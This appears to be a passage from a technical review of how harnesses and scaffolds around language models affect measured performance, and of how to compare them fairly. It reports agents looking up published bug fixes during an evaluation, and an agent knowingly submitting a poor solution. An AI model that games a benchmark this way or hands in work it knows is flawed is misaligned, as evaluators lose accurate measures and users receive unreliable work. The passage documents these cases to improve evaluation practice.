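Shared errors were unusually rare to begin with. In two separate runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times. If the runs had shared half of their errors, about 11 moves would have been wrong in both. One move in the full experiment still needed 18 votes. In some answers, the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it tried to move a disk onto one buried under others.

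Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The prompt contained a complete strategy, so the model never had to plan. Every step was the same kind of small operation, and the current position held everything needed for the next step. Each step had only one right answer, which made votes easy to compare. The researchers knew every correct move, so they could measure the error rate in advance. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle in moments. Cognizant, whose lab led the work, describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan" in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025).

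In a smaller experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, the model had to find its own way to split a task. GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly divided a multiplication problem into simpler ones and voted on both the divisions and the answers. With enough votes, it solved all the tested five-digit multiplications and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is some evidence that the approach does not need a ready-made plan, though there is a well-known way to break multiplication into steps. The experiments do not support Meyerson and colleagues' broader claim that today's models have nearly all the raw intelligence needed to build superintelligent systems, because most valuable work has no known list of steps that a small model can get right.

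### Steps that voting cannot fix

Pushkin and Abbé's experiments show how quickly the method can fail. Their prompt gave o4-mini the full strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle that takes only 195 moves with *n* = 13 pieces of each colour. The model made each move in a separate call, and the winning answer needed a lead of three votes. It succeeded in 76% of runs at *n* = 11, 16% at *n* = 12 and none at *n* = 13.

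Checkers Jumping differs from the Towers of Hanoi in how errors are spread across moves. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping, the model made almost no errors on most moves, but from *n* = 12 it got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner must lead by three votes, and under 2% when it must lead by ten. A high average success rate per step is therefore not enough to predict success on the whole task.

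Their own method, LEAD, gives the model a little more context. When the votes on a move disagree, the harness prompts the model for the next eight moves, both from the current position and from the one before it, and takes a vote among the overlapping predictions. The model may get a move right in the middle of a sequence even if it gets the same move wrong at the start. LEAD raised success at *n* = 13 from zero to 76%, but it used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for simple voting. The weights did not change; the gain came from prompting the model in a way that it could already respond to correctly.

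Different models had trouble with largely different moves, which suggests that a mixed group of models might vote better, but results elsewhere are discouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that their vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer. Weak models may explain part of the vote's lower score, but models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models shared more errors, as did models from the same developer.

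*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates how much shared errors limit the gains from voting, using correlations measured between openly available models from different families. If each agent is 80% accurate, an infinitely large committee would still make 21% to 90% as many errors as a single agent. Accuracy would therefore rise to between 82% and about 96%. That range is so wide that a forecaster would need to measure the gain rather than assume a typical value.

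### Search with memory outside the model

Some problems require trying many possibilities and remembering which have failed. A harness can keep that record and ask the model only small questions. Gai, Block and Risteski proved in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) that this can let the system solve kinds of problems that a single pass through the model almost certainly can't.

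Their example is reachability. Take a railway network with one-way connections, and ask whether a traveller can get from station A to station E. The model only has to look up whether a direct connection exists between two given stations. The harness runs breadth-first search:

1. It marks A as visited and asks which stations have a direct connection from A. Suppose the answers are B and C.
2. It marks B and C as visited and asks which unvisited stations have a connection from either. Suppose the answer is D.
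3. It marks D and asks again. If there is nothing new, the search ends, and E is reachable only if the harness has marked it.

For *N* stations, this takes at most *N*² lookups and memory proportional to *N*, so 1,000 stations require at most a million very easy questions.

Answering the whole question in one pass is harder. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of stages of computation however large the network on the page is. Computer scientists describe such limits with classes of problems:

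- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuits may get wider as the input grows, but not deeper. Looking up one connection is in AC⁰.
- TC⁰ also allows gates that count, for example to check whether most of their inputs are on. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, everything a fixed-depth transformer can compute in one pass is in TC⁰.
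- NL contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve with very little memory, enough to hold a few positions in the input, if it is allowed lucky guesses. Reachability is in NL, because the machine can remember its current station and guess the next train.

Reachability is also one of the hardest problems in NL, in the sense that simple AC⁰ circuits can translate every other NL problem into it. So if a fixed-depth transformer could solve every reachability problem in one pass, all of NL would lie inside TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that NL does not lie inside TC⁰, but nobody has proved this, so the theorem is conditional on that assumption.

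The result also covers models that write a chain of reasoning before answering, as long as the chain's length grows only logarithmically with the input's length. There are few enough possible chains of that length that one circuit could check them all in parallel, with two extra layers.

In this example, the search algorithm does the difficult work, and it could read the connections from a table instead of asking a language model. The mechanism is more interesting when only a model can answer the small questions, such as whether one line of a proof follows from another. But the model will sometimes be wrong, and the theorem assumes that every lookup is correct. If a model wrongly reported a connection in 0.1% of a million lookups, the harness would search a network with about 1,000 nonexistent trains.

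### Can training replace the search?

Gai and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to work without its harness. They used distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's output, in this case the records of a complete harness run. For competition mathematics, the teacher was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, in a tree-shaped harness. In the largest version, 64 calls each proposed a solution, and 21 further calls combined these in groups of four until one solution was left.

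With these 85 calls, the teacher solved 43.6% of 500 test problems, up from about 31% with a single call. A student of the same size, trained to write the whole record in one go, levelled off near 36%, keeping less than half of the gain. Training more of its parameters added only about two points. A student with 4 billion parameters did better than the teacher, but it was probably better at mathematics before this training, so its score does not show how much it learned from the records.

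Experiments with tiny networks on bracket sequences and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban gave similar results. More data and longer training barely helped students of the same size, while larger students narrowed the gap and sometimes overtook the teacher. These results fit the idea that limited capacity was the obstacle but do not prove that the theorem explains it. Gai and colleagues tested only imitation of written records, so another training method might have transferred more.

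Longer reasoning can also close the gap. In a test on arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, a model trained to write out 19 or 20 of the steps matched the harness, even though the harness had a perfect checker that knew the correct steps. Models trained to write out far fewer steps fell far behind. The theorem applies only to short answers from a model of fixed depth, and current reasoning models routinely write thousands of tokens, so it does not imply that a task will always need an external harness.

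A worst-case theorem also doesn't predict average gains. If 99% of station pairs in a railway network have a route between them, a model that always answers "yes" when asked whether a route exists is right 99% of the time, even if no single pass can solve every case. The size of the gain on real work has to be measured. When Gai and colleagues put a similar tree around QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write olympiad proofs, and tested it on 300 problems, versions with five to seven calls showed no clear improvement. Only a version with 40 calls clearly improved the results.

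## Measuring a gain when only the harness changes

Researchers measure a system-level gain by running the same model on the same tasks in two harnesses and comparing the results. In published comparisons, the difference in accuracy ranges from undetectable to more than 30 percentage points, and the difference in cost ranges from almost none to a hundredfold. Much of this variation comes from the choice of baseline and from other conditions that changed along with the harness.

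### The procedure

1. Fix the exact model version and its settings, such as how much it may reason before answering.
2. Fix the tasks before seeing any results.
3. Give both harnesses the same tools and the same access to information.
4. Set the same token budget and number of attempts, and count the calls that helper agents make.
5. Run every task in both harnesses, then run each harness again with nothing changed.
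6. Compare the results task by task.
7. Report the difference with its uncertainty and the cost per solved task.

The model version can change without the researcher doing anything. While Liu and Han (2026) were comparing coding harnesses for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a vendor retired one of the models they were using and redirected its name to a successor. Liu and Han treated the successor as a separate model.

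The third step depends on the question. Tools are part of a harness, so someone choosing between finished products should leave each product's own tools in place. But if the tools differ, you cannot tell from the result whether a particular feature, such as a planning stage, caused the gain.

In either case, researchers need to control what information agents can access. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could use the web, and in 312 of 439 trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they looked up the published fix for the bug they were meant to repair. Agents passed 96% of the trials in which they found the fix, compared with 71% of those in which they never used the network. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked network access.

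### Telling a gain from chance

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks in the old harness and 58 in the new one. The usual test, McNemar's, uses only the tasks whose outcomes differ between harnesses, because the rest are no evidence that either harness is better. If the outcomes differ on ten tasks and the model solves nine of those only in the new harness, the evidence for a gain is fairly good, because ten coin flips would be at least that lopsided only about 2% of the time. If they differ on 30 tasks and the model solves 19 of those only in the new harness, the gain is still eight points, but 30 coin flips would be at least that lopsided about 20% of the time.

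Outcomes also differ between two runs of the same harness, because models generate text partly at random. Liu and Han used this variation as a baseline. They ran seven models in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding product), OpenCode (an open-source product) and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench problems, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harness also changed 13%, while switching model changed 26%.

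These rates determine how many tasks a study needs. Two runs on 45 tasks differ on about six of them, so even a real gap of 13 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 5 points. Many published harness gains are smaller than 12 points, and some are smaller than 5.

A single run can mislead even on the larger set. OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, both running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, were 0.2 points apart in the first run and 3.4 points apart in the second. The second run alone would have counted as a significant harness effect, but over both runs the gap was 1.8 points, which was not significant.

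Liu and Han found no harness that was best across models. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. But some pairings of harness and model showed sizeable effects, in opposite directions. OpenCode trailed Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. An average near zero can therefore hide gains and losses that matter to anyone using a specific model.

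### The 28-point gap on GAIA

The largest gap in a controlled study comes from Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and compared three harnesses:

- a simple ReAct loop
- a planner that suggests steps, an actor that carries them out and a rater that can send the answer back
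- a planner that writes one complete plan, which an executor then follows

Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI attempted 139 questions three times in each harness. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error. Starace estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of the questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time. The bootstrap kept all three attempts at a question together because they are not independent.

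On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These scores exclude runs spoiled by a software defect that affected only the two planning harnesses. Anthropic's service returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library did not recognise. If the spoiled runs count as failures, the 84% drops to 70% and the gap shrinks from 28 points to 14.

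Counting the spoiled runs penalises the planning harness for a fault in someone else's software. Excluding them may overstate its performance, because the defect appeared when the system had removed earlier web addresses from a long conversation, and long conversations may be more common on hard questions.

The tools also differed. The simple loop had a web browser, while the planning harnesses had web search and a text editor. Only the two planning harnesses had identical tools, and with Opus they scored 84% and 82% after the spoiled runs were excluded. The difference in tools could therefore account for much of the 28 points.

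Results from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, are better evidence that a harness's structure can matter. On the harder questions, it scored 51% with the planner, actor and rater and 25% with the single plan, using the same tools. Counting the spoiled runs as failures reduces this gap from 26 points to 20. But the single-plan harness also did worse than the simple loop, which scored 31%, so part of the gap exists because a poorly matched harness lowered the score.

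Starace had intended to leave the models' reasoning modes on but turned them off to control costs. A separate planning stage probably helps more when the model cannot reason at length by itself. The results may therefore overstate what the same harnesses would add to a model with reasoning turned on.

### Small gaps in autonomous work

In February 2026, METR tested whether the AI companies' own coding products lengthen their models' time horizons. It compared Claude Code with a simple ReAct loop on Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with METR's Triframe harness on GPT-5. For each action, Triframe requests strategic advice, generates several possible actions in parallel, uses further model calls to rate them, and carries out the best one.

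Claude Code produced a longer time horizon than METR's own harness in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, or about half. Codex did so in 14.5%, so METR's harness was usually ahead with GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant. These percentages indicate confidence about which harness is better, not the size of the gap. The results make a huge advantage for the commercial products unlikely, but time horizons have wide margins of error, so the test could easily miss a moderate one.

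METR checked whether the products needed more tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million. Opus's score in Claude Code was still rising near the limit, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

A second study of autonomous coding also found small differences in accuracy. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, for 300 trials in all. For the same model, success rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points. The 95% interval for the largest gap ran from 0 to 18 points, so 50 tasks were too few to rule out a substantial effect.

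The difference in token use was far larger. Vats and Golev divided all the tokens a system used, including those from failed attempts, by the number of tasks it solved. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, the harness Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. OpenCode had no limit on turns while the other harnesses had a limit of 40, but this explains little of the difference, because most OpenCode runs ended in fewer than 40 turns and it averaged only slightly more turns than Goose.

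The way tokens are counted is a more serious problem. Goose's total is about 750 tokens per turn, compared with roughly 26,000 for OpenCode. An agent normally resends its instructions and the growing conversation every turn, so 750 is suspiciously low. Goose reports only one total, which may leave out repeated input. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust, though they list accounting differences as a likely contributor to it. Liu and Han priced each run's tokens at the vendors' list prices and found much smaller differences. Depending on the model, the most expensive harness cost from under 10% more than the cheapest to about four times as much.

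### Price and performance on a public leaderboard

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost for models in more than one harness. Their data cover 18 models and eight benchmarks in areas such as coding, web browsing and science. They usually compared a harness built for the benchmark with the leaderboard's general harness, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

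In the strongest cases, the specialist harness reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, which Gundlach and colleagues liken to roughly two years of falling prices. They compared the best accuracy available at each price in each harness. The best result can come from different models at different prices, so the hundredfold figure doesn't isolate the harness's effect on a single unchanged model.

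They also tested whether harnesses or models explain more of the variation in accuracy. A regression on price and benchmark alone explained about 52% of it, and adding the harness's identity improved the fit more than adding the model's. But the method favours harnesses in two ways. Most harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit each of them to its own benchmark, while each model gets a single value for all eight benchmarks. Controlling for price also removes some of the difference between models, because better models usually cost more. The result therefore supports only the conclusion that the choice of harness mattered a great deal among systems of similar price on this leaderboard.

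### Why the results disagree

A gain is measured against a baseline, and the leaderboard's general harness is a weak baseline for some tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects scores on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% in the general harness and 68% in SWE-agent, a harness made for software repair. GPT-5 scored 12% and 46% respectively. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline without any tools would have made the alternatives look even better. But a simple baseline can be strong. In Liu and Han's tests, mini-SWE-agent matched Claude Code on average with only a command line, which was all the model needed for the job.

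A specialist harness has a further advantage, because its designer knew what the tasks would be. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the specialist harness made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, the specialist harness helped some models and hurt others. Claude Code, Codex and METR's harnesses are fairly general, so comparisons between them leave out most of the gain from tailoring a system to one kind of work.

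Studies also differ in whether they emphasise accuracy or cost. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that the harness had little effect on accuracy over 100 tasks, but that costs varied between harnesses. *A²E* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 in nine harnesses. On DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, success rates were similar while token use varied almost tenfold. Success rates varied much more on two versions of τ-Bench, which tests agents in customer service, so the effect on accuracy is not always small, even with a recent model.

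Results also depend on how well the model, harness and task match, as *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found across 66 combinations of models, harnesses and benchmarks. In Guo and colleagues' data from the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, another set of command-line tasks, GPT-5 scored 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex. METR found no benefit from using Codex with GPT-5, but it compared Codex with Triframe, which is more elaborate than mini-SWE-agent. The leaderboard entries were separate submissions, not a controlled experiment, so other settings may also have contributed to the 16-point gap.

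Finally, all these studies tested agents working without a person, but people usually use Claude Code and Codex interactively. METR saw signs of this mismatch in its transcripts. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more for a user who did not exist. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once noticed at the last step of a plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. A person would probably have told it to try again. Autonomous tests don't measure how much a harness helps by making such corrections easy.

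### Does METR's chart miss progress in harnesses?

In April 2026, critics of METR's time-horizon chart argued that it had underestimated AI capabilities since Claude Code and Codex appeared in 2025. Programmers had noticed a dramatic improvement that year, and the critics attributed much of it to these new harnesses. They believed METR tested models only in a proprietary harness, Inspect, that was almost certainly worse than the commercial products.

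METR replied that it had already tested both products and found no significant difference, and the critics corrected their post. METR had also tried Claude Code with two earlier models and Codex with a later one, and seen no major improvement. As it had explained in January 2026, Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, not a proprietary one. METR runs the ReAct and Triframe harnesses on it.

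The reply answers the complaint for autonomous tasks like METR's, but it does not settle what programmers experienced. They were working interactively, and they could not separate the effects of Opus 4.5 from those of a major Claude Code update released at about the same time. METR also agreed that its suite had too few long tasks, which makes comparisons between harnesses less precise for the strongest models.

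Liu and Han provide more direct evidence about progress in harnesses. They ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old version of Claude Code, and it solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks. In the current version it solved 35 or 36, at more than twice the cost per trial. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one coding harness, in which the score with a fixed model did not improve significantly while token use nearly doubled. For autonomous software repair, at least, a chart that left out the past year's new harness versions would have omitted very little progress.

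### How comparisons go wrong

| Fault | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden extra compute | The gain comes with more tokens, calls or time | Give the old harness the same total budget |
| Harness fitted to the benchmark | The gain shrinks on new tasks | Keep some tasks unseen until the design is final |
| Broken wrapper | Runs end early, return nothing or fail on formatting | Read transcripts where one harness does much worse |
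| Vendor-tuned score | Outsiders cannot reproduce the gain | Have an independent group run both harnesses |
| Leaked answers | Scores drop when the network is off | Block access and search the logs |

Equal limits on turns do not guarantee equal compute. One turn in Triframe includes several proposals and ratings, while one turn in a ReAct loop is a single model call. In Liu and Han's study, the limit of 300 steps covered only the main conversation, so any calls by helper agents did not count toward it. Limits on total tokens or total cost are harder to get around, provided every harness counts them the same way.

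A developer can overfit a harness to a benchmark without cheating. Trying fifty prompts on the same hundred tasks and keeping the best selects partly for luck. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialist harnesses in their data may be overfitted in this way and might not do as well on other tasks.

A wrapper is the code that connects a harness to the test, and faults in it can change the score more than any real effect does. In one comparison that Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and rescored them. Such faults usually lower the new harness's score, because researchers have already debugged the harness they use every day.

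It can be hard to tell whether a gap between harnesses reflects their overall design or a single faulty setting. OpenCode's worse results with Qwen3.8-27B seem to come largely from a limit on the length of a single response. In 34 trials, a response hit the limit and OpenCode did not ask the model to continue. All but one of those trials failed. Claude Code had responses cut off in 52 trials, but it nearly always prompted the model to continue. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 trials, though the increase was not quite statistically significant. A user who never changes the limit does get worse results, but this doesn't show that OpenCode's overall design is worse.

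Vendors have an incentive to publish the most favourable combination of model and harness. Zhang and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent and 72% to 75% with xAI's own harness. The higher score may be accurate, but comparing it with a competitor's score in a standard harness would credit Grok with the harness's contribution. Zhipu AI has advertised a gain of 2.4 points over Claude Code for its own harness with its own model, but unchanged reruns on SWE-bench Verified have differed by as much as 6 points.

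### Credit for the model, the harness and the combination

Zhang and colleagues propose a method for dividing the credit. An evaluation should include at least two models and two harnesses, in all four combinations, with everything else equal. In this invented example, a company announces that its system has improved from 40% to 75%:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% |
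| New model | 55% | 75% |

The new harness adds 10 points to the old model, and the new model adds 15 points in the old harness. The remaining 10 points appear only when the new model runs in the new harness, and statisticians call this the interaction. We can divide up the 35-point improvement only if we have the scores for the old model in the new harness (50%) and the new model in the old harness (55%). Zhang and colleagues also want every published score to come with a "harness card" that describes how the system executes tasks, provides tools, manages context, schedules retries, keeps logs, verifies results and limits permissions.

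They argue more broadly that, on long tasks and among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. They tested this by running three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance between models.

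That ratio needs some care. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, prove that the interaction is part of both averages:

average harness variance = harness effect + interaction
average model variance = model effect + interaction

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the apparent variance between harnesses is 18.5 squared percentage points, of which 16.7 is the harness effect and 1.8 is interaction. The apparent variance between models is 2.4, of which only 0.6 is the model effect and the other 1.8 is interaction. Removing the interaction from both raises the ratio of harness variance to model variance from 7.8 to nearly 30.

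The study's design made a large ratio likely, though. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with nearly equal leaderboard scores, and their weakest harness had no retries after tool failures, no compression of old messages and no checks. They also report that models changed places in six of nine possible comparisons, but three of these reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one task in one of two runs. When models are further apart, the harness matters less relative to the model. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and attributed about a quarter of the variation to the harness and its interaction with the model combined. In another benchmark that Liu and Han cite, scores varied by 4.9 points when one model ran in five harnesses, and by 16.8 points when twelve models ran in one harness.

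Zhang and colleagues accept that the field could validly compare models by adopting a standard harness, but the resulting ranking would hold only for that harness and would hide any improvement from a better one. They also respond to the objection that separating the model from the harness is artificial because users always get both together. They answer that a buyer can judge the whole system, but anyone who reads a score as a fact about the model needs to know what the harness contributed.

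They are less convincing on whether better models will make harnesses unnecessary. They point out that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved, but this doesn't show that the added complexity helps. The 35 releases that used more tokens without scoring higher suggest that some of it doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues say their thesis would be refuted by a test on long tasks, with comparable models, in which the model matters more than the harness. Liu and Han's results come close to such a test. Depending on the harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview each solved an average of between 18 and 25 of the 45 hard tasks, most of which would take a programmer one to four hours. For these three models, the average variance between models is almost three times the variance between harnesses. This suggests that the harness stops being the dominant factor once all the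 harnesses in a comparison are competent, but it doesn't decisively refute the thesis, because with only 45 tasks, chance contributes a lot to both figures.

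## Whether stronger models gain more or less from a harness

A new harness may add more points to an old model than to its successor, or fewer. Suppose three generations of a model score 20%, 40% and 60% in a simple loop, and a forecaster extrapolates from those scores. If the best harness adds 20, 10 and 5 points, the forecaster badly underestimates the first generation but is nearly right about the third, because better models can already do more of what the harness helped with. If it adds 5, 10 and 20 points, better models and better harnesses increase each other's effect, and the forecaster's underestimate grows with each generation.

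### Where gains shrink

The gain from a fuller harness shrinks most clearly with stronger models in software repair. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared public scores on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of tasks, and OpenHands, a fuller open-source harness, solved 13.6 points more. With Claude 4 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent solved 64.9%, and OpenHands' lead fell to 5.5 points. Two other harnesses' leads over mini-SWE-agent fell from 9.6 to 4.1 points and from 10.4 to 7.5. These scores are leaderboard entries, so settings other than the model and harness may also have differed.

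Hu and colleagues then ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models themselves, in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another collection of software repairs. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest, a difference of about ten tasks, which chance could explain. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the weakest one little, helped the middle ones more, and led by only 0.6 points with the strongest. A model may need some minimum ability to use a complex harness, and a strong enough model can manage without one.

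*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences on tasks with very long inputs. In one task, the model must find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict the rest, and it scores only if it names exactly those 15. The table compares scores from putting the whole text in the model's input with scores from the best of four harnesses, averaged over four tasks.

| Model | Whole text in the input | Best harness | Gain in points |
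|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 38.5% | 38.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 42.5% | 33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 25% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 60% | 68% | 8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.5 |

Kimi-K2.6 is the exception, and its result suggests the same minimum as the DeepSeek results. Qwen and Kimi both start at zero, but one gains 38.5 points and the other almost nothing, so their starting scores could not have predicted the difference.

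The strongest model, GPT-5.6-sol, gained 8 points on average with mini-SWE-agent, all of it from the memos. Its score there rose from 44% to 100% because it collected the facts in a table and checked them with a short program. It did worse on the other three tasks than with no harness. The other three harnesses lowered its average, and OpenCode cut its score from 44% to zero on a task that involves finding equivalent programs. A badly matched harness can therefore lower a strong model's score by far more than a good one raises it.

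The weaker models' gains were expensive. Qwen in OpenCode cost about $7.06 per problem, while GPT-5.6-sol without a harness cost $0.82 and scored 21.5 points higher.

### Where gains grow

Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on less familiar work. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch after running a finished copy to see how it behaves. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest Qwen and DeepSeek models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On all 200 tasks, OpenCode added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with only 2.7 and 0.6 points on software repair. Likewise, on GitTaskBench, a set of 54 varied tasks that involve using existing code, OpenCode helped only models in the middle or upper part of each family.

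Transcripts suggest that the fuller harness Hu and colleagues built led the agent to explore more. When rebuilding a calendar program, an agent in mini-SWE-agent tried the original only three times before writing its own version, which passed 62% of the tests. In the fuller harness, the agent tried the original 45 times, and its version passed 75%. More exploration helps only a model that can turn what it learns into thousands of lines of working code.

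Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of harness on GAIA. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps for the same models were 26, 22 and 28 points. These figures exclude the runs that a software defect spoiled.

A gap between the best and worst harness can arise because the worst one does harm, so the gain over the simple loop is more informative. On the harder questions, the harness with a planner, actor and rater added 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. The gain seems to grow with strength across these three models, although the harnesses had different tools. But the same harness added only 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 for GPT-5.5, neither clearly different from zero. Both are strong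 models, so strength alone cannot explain which models benefit.

### How both patterns can arise

Voting on each step of a task can produce both patterns. Suppose a harness takes the majority answer from three independent tries at every step, and the task succeeds only if every step is right. The table shows four models of increasing accuracy on a short task and a long one.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps, no vote | 10 steps, vote | Gain in points | 100 steps, no vote | 100 steps, vote | Gain in points |
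|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.7% | 33.3% | 22.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 75.3% | 40.4 | 0.0% | 5.8% | 5.8 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 93.0% | 33.1 | 0.6% | 48.3% | 47.7 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 99.7% | 9.3 | 36.6% | 97.1% | 60.5 |

As the model improves from 90% to 99% per step, the harness's gain falls from 40 points to 9 on the short task and rises from 6 to 60 on the long one. The long task follows the same curve later, with its gain dropping back to 9.5 points at 99.9% per step. Real harnesses do much more than vote, but the example fits the contrast between software repair and ProgramBench. A forecaster who follows one benchmark for long enough will therefore probably see the harness's gain shrink, even if the gain is growing on harder work.

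### How the choice of measure can create a trend

Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a strong model has less room to gain points. Suppose a harness raises a weak model from 20% to 40% and a strong one from 80% to 95%. In points, the gain shrinks from 20 to 15. Statisticians often use the odds instead, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

weak model: 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 rises to 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, or 2.7 times
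strong model: 0.80/0.20 = 4 rises to 0.95/0.05 = 19, or 4.75 times

The gain in log-odds, the natural logarithm of these ratios, grows from 0.98 to 1.56. Both measures are valid, since points show how many more tasks get done and log-odds account for the limited room for change near 0% and 100%.

OpenHands' gain on SWE-bench Verified shrinks on either measure, falling from 0.57 to 0.25 in log-odds, so the ceiling does not fully explain the decline. The gain also shrank on LongHarness Bench, where the best harness multiplied the odds of success by 7 for GLM-5.3, 3 for Gemini and 1.4 for GPT-5.6-sol. The ratio is undefined for the two models that started at zero. Starace's regression used log-odds and combined both levels of difficulty. The two planning harnesses multiplied Opus's odds by about 3.3 and 3.6, and most of the other models gained less.

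The answer also depends on which harnesses are compared. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran five harnesses, including their own, Mingbird, on 18 office and coding tasks with four small models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the last column shows the change per tenfold increase in model size, with its 95% interval.

| Measure of the harness's effect | 0.75B | 1.9B | 3.7B | 4.7B | Change per tenfold |
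|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst of five | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.78 | +0.20 (−0.08 to +0.48) |
| Best minus worst, without mini-SWE-agent | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.32 | +0.01 (−0.30 to +0.26) |
| Mingbird minus goose | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.26 | −0.20 (−0.49 to +0.10) |
| Mingbird minus its best rival | 0.46 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.07 | −0.59 (−0.84 to −0.25) |

In the same runs, the gain from a better harness can appear to rise, show no trend or fall steeply as models get stronger, depending on which harnesses are compared. The apparent rise comes from mini-SWE-agent, which stayed near the bottom while the best harness improved, because most of these small models could not follow its strict reply format. The steep fall occurs because pi improved from 0.17 to 0.89 as the models grew, while Mingbird started at 0.66 and had less room to improve. The jump at 3.7B probably reflects a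 change of model family, since the other three models are all from Qwen. At 4.7B, Mingbird led goose by 0.26 across all 15 tasks, but both had perfect scores on six of them. On the other nine, Mingbird's lead was 0.44.

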